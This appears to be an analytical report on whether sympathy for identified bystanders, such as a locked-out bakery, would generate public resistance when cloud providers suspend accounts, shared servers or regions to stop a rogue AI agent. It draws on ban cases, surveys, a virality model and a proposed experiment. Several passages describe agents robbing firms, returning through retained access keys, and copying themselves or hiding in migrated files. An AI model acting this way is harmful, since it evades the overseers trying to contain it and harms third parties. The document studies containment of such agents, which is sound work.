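| Google, November 2026 | Noah Dunnagan | One account in the famous case, total unpublished | Within a day | Exemption and revision |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Almost nobody | 11.4 million accounts | Unpublished | 42,000 exemptions |
| Google Cloud and Railway, May 2026 | Railway, as a company | Over three million users of Railway, and many other accounts | 19 minutes for the account, about eight hours for the service | Exemption |
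| Meta, 2026 | Camille Hanson, Athenia Rodney and a few others | Thousands, according to press reports | In Rodney's case, after a newspaper intervened | Exemptions for some |
| No-IP, 2014 | No-IP, as a company | 1.8 million customers, by No-IP's count | Within days | Abandonment, with a narrower measure instead |
| DNSChanger, 2012 | Nobody | About four million computers at first, over 200,000 at the end | No loss before the deadline | Revision |

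The only measure to be abandoned was dropped after a failure that hit a huge group with a company to represent it, and the longest delay protected people known only as a number. The famous individuals mostly got their own accounts back. This suggests that identified victims were not the main source of resistance. Six cases can't establish a rule, particularly when the losses, the companies and the decades differ, but they don't support the idea that one sympathetic victim will usually bring down a whole measure.

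Dunnagan's case is the most worrying exception. Google announced a permanent change to its recovery process two days after his post. The company may already have been planning the change, and Andersen's complaint and comments from well-known executives added pressure.

### What people say they would suspend

Researchers can survey people who have nothing at stake. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) showed Americans hypothetical social media posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. Respondents also saw information about the user and the consequences of the misinformation. They then chose whether to remove the post and whether to suspend the account behind it, according to the University of Bristol's *Research finds public broadly favour taking action*.

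The 2,564 respondents judged 40,845 cases, about 16 each. They chose to remove the post in about 66% of cases. In about 45% they suspended the account, temporarily or permanently, and in another 33% they only sent a warning. Removal and suspension were both more likely when the consequences were severe or the user had offended before. The person behind the account, that person's politics and the number of followers had little or no effect. Republicans were consistently less willing than Democrats to act.

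This conjoint experiment varied several features at random to estimate how much each one mattered. It resembles a shutdown decision more closely than a charity appeal does, because respondents could see both the account holder and the harm to others. The harm mattered much more than who the account holder was. That suggests a provider would gain more support by describing what the agent was about to do than it would lose if a newspaper described the baker.

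But every account had spread misinformation, and respondents still chose not to suspend in more than half the cases. They were also shown a list of each user's characteristics, which is very different from a story about someone's ruined Saturday. A provider can't assume that they would readily accept the suspension of a customer who had done nothing wrong.

### Opposition in 2026

Nobody appears to have campaigned against the measures that stopped the rogue agents of 2026. Reuters instead reported "mounting scrutiny" of the AI companies over the agents' activity. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, complained that the US government had ordered no investigation or product recall.

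This silence is weak evidence that people will accept a shutdown. The publicly known victims were organisations that the agents had already reached, and there were no reports of large numbers of customers losing service when the companies stopped the agents. In the bakery example, by contrast, the shutdown itself hurts the identifiable victim. A fair test would need a shutdown that hurt an identifiable bystander and prevented harm that never became visible.

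People did object that year when an entire model became unavailable. On 12 June, a US government order over unspecified national security concerns led Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models worldwide. No rogue agent was involved. Forward Future (2026) reports that 76 security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, arguing that they deprived defenders of critical tools. The experts spoke for everyone who might suffer an attack that a better-equipped defender would have stopped. Those people are statistical victims, like the hundred firms. The protests over GPT-4o, by contrast, came mostly from users describing their own loss. Neither group needed press coverage of an individual victim to prompt its objections.

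### Why famous cases mislead

People hear about a wrongful suspension because somebody chose to publicise it, and that selection can make publicity seem more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 suspended customers appeal and 100 of them are innocent. The provider restores 80% of the innocent customers and none of the guilty ones, regardless of press coverage. Reporters check their facts and write about ten customers, all innocent. The provider restores eight of these ten, and 72 of the other 990. Someone comparing 80% with 7% would conclude that publicity makes a very large difference, even though it has no effect in this example.

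Comparing Dunnagan's quick success with the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded at Anthropic has the same weakness. The two companies also have different rules, and the comparison is between one person and 398,000.

Famous victims often have unusual connections as well. Sharma notes that Dunnagan had "a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory, while most people have only an appeal form. Hanson had nearly a million followers, and Railway had its account manager. A bakery with 300 followers might deserve more sympathy than any of them and still wait for weeks. The opposite error is also possible, since companies may settle embarrassing cases before they reach the press, which keeps those successes from becoming public.

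The mistakes in these cases could also be corrected with little risk. Google put nobody in danger by restoring Dunnagan's account. Restoring the bakery's account is riskier if the agent might still have the account's access keys. If there is a 5% chance that the agent returns through that account and robs all hundred firms, exempting the bakery leads to five robbed firms on average. A provider that understood this risk should resist longer than Google did, or insist on replacing the keys first. No-IP is the closest case, because returning the domains could have helped the criminals. The two companies in that case agreed to disable the malicious addresses.

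A company could test how publicity affects its decisions by having experienced employees review a random sample of refused appeals without knowing about any press interest. If they restore accounts at about the same rate as the company does after a journalist calls, the journalist's main contribution is probably to get somebody to read the file. If they restore far fewer from equally strong files, the company is giving way to pressure and should expect to do the same after a shutdown.

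## How much resistance the effect predicts for each kind of shutdown

The bakery's story changes a shutdown only if the suspension harms the owner, the story spreads, readers sympathise, some of them press the provider to change course, and the provider yields. The identifiable victim effect is a claim about whether readers sympathise and perhaps about whether they press the provider.

### Which steps the evidence covers

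Charity experiments skip the first two steps, because the researchers give every participant the victim's story. The experiments measure sympathy directly and use donations as a stand-in for pressure. None includes a decision maker who might yield, so the evidence on the last step comes from real cases.

The averages from those experiments allow a rough estimate of how much identification could change opinion. Suppose 30% of readers would oppose the suspension if the newspaper mentioned only "a small business". If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of *d* = 0.10 raises opposition to about 34% when the newspaper identifies the bakery. The average corrected for publication bias would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the original 30%, and the 11-point shift in Ritov and Garcia's ventilator studies would raise it to 41%. With *d* = 0.10, identifying the bakery creates a majority against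 the suspension only if at least 46% of readers would oppose it anyway.

Studies of laws named after victims come closer to the fourth step, because they measure support for a rule. *Driving Public Support* (2022) describes a survey of 1,000 American adults about a proposed law against using a handheld phone while driving. In eight of nine versions, the law was named after a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email. The ninth mentioned only "recent high-profile accidents". The odds of strong support were 1.61 times as high for the named laws (*d* ≈ 0.26), or roughly 51% of people compared with 39%.

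That effect is larger than the charity replications suggest, but the named versions also told the story of a death. Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022), in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, surveyed 524 Americans and found no general advantage for titles with victims' names. Right-leaning participants even rated one conservative law at about six on a ten-point scale when its title named a victim, compared with nine when the title was an acronym. The story may therefore matter more than the name. *The power of victim narrative* (2026) studied bills that come with both a victim's name and story, and reports that the combination increases voters' sympathy and support.

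The effect in *Driving Public Support* also depended on the victim. A law named after Latisha Davis won more strong support than one named after Trisha Davis, although the accident was the same. The survey took place in August 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, which may explain the difference. A provider would find it hard to predict which of its twelve customers would move people most.

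In these studies, the named victim was a reason to support a protective rule. The equivalent in a shutdown is a firm that the agent has already robbed, whose story might increase support for the suspension. The bakery's story is a reason to oppose the suspension, and nobody has run the same kind of survey with a victim who was harmed by the rule itself.

*Driving Public Support* cites Fanarraga's count, in which more than half of the federal laws named after victims had failed at first without the victim's name. But bills often need several attempts, so some of these might have passed the next time under any title.

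### Why a small effect can go with many famous cases

Suppose a provider suspends *N* accounts, a share *f* of them wrongly, and each wronged customer's story has a chance *p* of spreading widely. Each story stays obscure with probability 1 − *p*. If the stories spread independently, all *Nf* of them stay obscure with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nf*), so the chance of at least one famous case is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nf*).

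If *f* = 1% and *p* = 0.1% (both invented figures), suspending 10,000 accounts wrongs 100 customers and has about a 10% chance of producing a famous case. Suspending a million accounts wrongs 10,000 customers, with a chance of over 99.9%. The chance rises because a hundred times as many stories could catch on, not because readers are more sympathetic.

Anthropic reported reversing 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026, up from 0.12% in the second half of 2025. If every reversal corrected a mistake, these rates are minimum values for *f*, because some wrongly banned customers don't appeal and others lose their appeals.

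The values of *p* come from *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), which tracked about a billion chains of posts on Twitter, each starting with a link to a news story, video, picture or petition. About one chain in 4,000 grew to 100 posts, and one in 100,000 grew to 1,000. The table combines these rates with several numbers of wronged customers.

| Wronged customers | Where the number comes from | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in 4,000 | *p* = 1 in 100,000 |
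|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider's list of 400 accounts | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% of 10,000 accounts | 9.5% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,700 | Anthropic's reversals, July–December 2025 | 82% | 35% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% of a million accounts | Over 99.9% | 92% | 9.5% |
| 42,000 | Anthropic's reversals, January–June 2026 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 34% |

The answer depends heavily on *p*, and Twitter data from 2011 and 2012 is a poor basis for estimating it because most of those links had nothing to do with complaints. A locked-out customer might also post ten times, not post at all, or call a newspaper instead.

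The chance of spreading also differs greatly between customers. Goel and colleagues found that a popular item's reach depended mostly on its largest single broadcast, not on long chains of people passing it on. Ed Andersen's complaint about fried chicken fits this pattern. Sharma describes how Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, quoted it to his followers, and Elon Musk then quoted Sweeney. But such differences barely change the formula's result. If one of 100 wronged customers has a 10% chance of becoming famous and the others have none, the chance of a famous case is 10%, compared with 9.5% if each customer has a 0.1% chance.

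The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Suppose that a larger news story crowds out every complaint on half of all weekends, and that *p* is 0.2% on the other half, so the average is still 0.1%. The chance of a famous case barely changes for 10,000 accounts, at 9.1%, but for a million accounts it falls from over 99.9% to 50%.

Publicity about one case also brings out others. After reports of mistaken bans at Meta, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about their own bans, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Andersen's complaint similarly kept the Google story going, although he had lost a payments account and never said that he had lost his whole Google account. Sharma notes that this distinction disappeared as the post spread. Famous cases therefore probably cluster, with many incidents producing none and others producing several.

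The provider can also receive many letters when identification has only a small effect on the average reader. Suppose a million people read about the bakery, their anger follows a bell curve, and only those at least three standard deviations above the average write to the provider. Without identification, about 1,350 people write. If identification makes everybody angrier by 0.10 standard deviations, about 1,870 do, most of whom would have written anyway.

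### Four kinds of shutdown

The predictions below assume that at least one innocent customer objects publicly. The percentages are judgements based on the experiments and a handful of cases, not calculations.

| Measure | Most likely result of the resistance | Confidence | What identification adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Exemption | High, about 90% | May help the owner get a hearing |
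| A large batch of accounts | Exemptions for the customers who become known, with no revision | Moderate, about 60% | Influences who gets an exemption |
| A shared server | Revision | Moderate, about 60% | Little, because the tenants can complain together |
| A whole provider or region | Revision | Low, about 45% | Little, unless somebody dies |

When a company shuts down one account, exempting it takes little effort and satisfies the only person complaining. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost clients when she lost the Instagram account she had spent five years building. Meta restored it the same week the BBC asked about her case. It often did this when the BBC raised individual cases, while denying that Facebook or Instagram had a wider problem. Such exemptions don't always last. Meta apologised to a former teacher for wrongly banning him, then banned him again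 hours after the BBC asked about his experience.

The 90% is the chance that the resistance achieves at most an exemption. An innocent owner's chance of getting an exemption is a separate figure, and it is much lower than 90% if no reporter calls about the case.

Shutting down a large batch of accounts is much more likely to produce famous cases, but the provider can still deal with them one at a time. Meta did roughly this, while Google also changed its recovery process, so a revision is a real possibility. The provider is unlikely to abandon the shutdown (perhaps a 5% chance), because that would give the agent its accounts back when a smaller concession is available.

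The provider can reduce the risk of a famous case by making fewer mistakes. At *p* = 0.1%, cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a famous case among 10,000 accounts from 9.5% to 1%. Spending an hour checking customer records before suspending anyone might therefore prevent more protest than issuing a sympathetic statement afterwards.

**A shared server.** If the agent runs on a machine that also hosts many customers' websites, nearly everyone the provider disconnects is innocent, so *f* is close to 100%. At *p* = 0.1%, disconnecting 2,000 innocent customers gives an 86% chance of a famous case, compared with 2% for suspending 2,000 separate accounts of which 1% are innocent.

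Exemptions are also harder to grant, because turning the machine back on for a clinic turns it back on for the agent too. The provider has to copy the clinic's files to a clean machine and check that the agent isn't hiding in them. Once it has worked out how to do that, it can do the same for every tenant, so the likely result is a revision. The No-IP and DNSChanger cases both ended with a less disruptive way to deal with the criminals, but neither involved an agent that could copy itself to the new machine. If moving the tenants takes too long, the provider may turn the server back on, so the risk of abandonment is higher than for a batch of accounts, perhaps 20%.

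**A whole provider or region.** When a shutdown cuts off millions of people, a newspaper can find a sympathetic victim in any town, but readers who have lost service don't need one to object to the shutdown. The closest recent case is the government order that led Anthropic to suspend its Fable and Mythos models in June. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) describes the order as a ban on all users outside the United States. Anthropic could not exempt anyone from it, so opponents had to persuade the government.

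Deaths are the exception. *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid* found that donations after natural disasters depended on how many people had died, not on how many survivors needed help. If reactions to a shutdown follow the same pattern, one patient who dies because a hospital lost its systems could arouse more opposition than a million people who can't work. That patient would also be an identified victim, so the effect of the death would be hard to separate from the effect of identification.

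A government would probably respond by revising the regional shutdown, reconnecting hospitals and other essential services first and setting an end date. It might abandon the shutdown altogether if several days passed with no visible attack, because people could take the quiet as proof that the danger was never real. Confidence in this prediction is low because no government has yet disconnected a region to stop an AI agent.

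### Other causes of resistance

Resistance to a shutdown is evidence of the identifiable victim effect only if it would have been weaker without an identified victim. Four other causes of resistance are at least as plausible.

Lost income is the simplest explanation, and it can affect the provider as well as the baker. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The figure shows that a provider can have a financial reason to limit suspensions, though those customers aren't bystanders. If income drives the resistance, we should expect the baker to object less once paid for the lost orders, and the provider to restore service to its largest customers before its most sympathetic ones.

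Exempting one person does little to stop a campaign by organised customers, who can keep up the pressure after their own cases are settled. Brittany Watson, from Ontario, started a petition about Meta's bans after losing her Facebook account for nine days and getting it back. More than 25,000 people signed within a few weeks, according to the BBC's *'There is a problem'*, and some users planned a class action. Goel and colleagues found that petitions spread through more rounds of sharing than news stories, pictures or videos, so they may depend less on a celebrity to spread them.

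Distrust of the provider was prominent in the Google case. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, complained that Google could ban an account with "No warning. No due process", and the programmer Steve Yegge expected to wait months before considering a Google model again. In Sharma's account, these objections were about Google's power over its customers. An outside body that reviewed suspensions might reduce that power, but restoring one account does not.

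People may also doubt the threat. If they don't believe the agent was about to rob anyone, any loss to a bystander will seem pointless, whether or not they know the bystander's name. The remedy is evidence, such as the queue of targets recovered from the agent.

An identified victim can become the public face of any of these complaints. Another paper called *What's in a Name?*, unrelated to the one on sexual harassment, examined American laws named after victims and found that in most cases lawmakers used the victim's name to pass legislation that served aims they already had. Customers who have long resented a provider's suspensions could likewise use the baker's photograph to campaign against them.

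### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test the effect by showing everyone the same suspension and varying only who is identified. Participants with nothing at stake would read that the suspension cost one business $2,000 in lost orders and saved another from a $2,000 theft. Investigators would know about the second business because it was next in the agent's queue.

The experiment would have four versions. The locked-out business would be either "a small business" or a bakery whose owner has a name, a photograph and a short story. The protected business would be either "a small business" or a pharmacy described in the same way. Because reactions to named victims vary so much, the researchers should create profiles of about a dozen owners and assign each at random to either role.

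The versions also need to be equally long and absorbing. *The As-If Machine* (2026) offers a model in its experiment on science funding. Some participants spent about six minutes co-writing a personal account of waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants, while a placebo group did a similar writing task with no policy content. In the suspension experiment, the unnamed versions could match the length of the named ones by explaining how cloud accounts work.

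Participants would rate their support for the suspension from 0 to 100. They would then choose whether the provider should keep the suspension, restore one account, change its procedure or restore every account. Finally, they could sign a real letter to cloud providers, so the study would measure public pressure on providers as well as opinion.

To have an 80% chance of detecting *d* = 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups needs

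*n* = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570 people per group.

Here 1.960 is how many standard errors from zero an estimate must be to count as significant, and 0.842 is how many more the true effect must be for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, *d* = 0.10 is a difference of only 2.5 points.

The total depends on the question.

| Question | People per version | Total |
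|---|---|---|
| Does naming the bakery matter, averaged over both descriptions of the protected business? | 785 | 3,140 |
| Does naming the bakery matter when the protected business is unnamed? | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Does naming the pharmacy change the effect of naming the bakery by 0.10? | 3,140 | 12,560 |

The middle row describes an ordinary shutdown, in which a newspaper can identify a bystander but nobody can identify the people who would have been harmed without the shutdown. The researchers should therefore recruit about 7,000 people, which allows for excluding a tenth of them.

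The same participants could help test the other causes. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that the provider had paid for the lost orders. Independently, half would read that a government agency had confirmed the planned theft, while the rest would have only the provider's word for it. Each change splits the whole sample in two, so neither requires more people. To separate distrust from doubt, the researchers would also ask participants how likely they think the theft was and how much they trust the provider. They could test for self-interest by comparing people who rent cloud services with people who don't.

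If naming the bakery lowered support for the provider by 2.5 points and confirmation from the agency raised it by ten, the provider would do better to arrange for outside confirmation than to worry about the photograph in the newspaper. If compensation made the largest difference, the provider should set aside money for bystanders before the next suspension.
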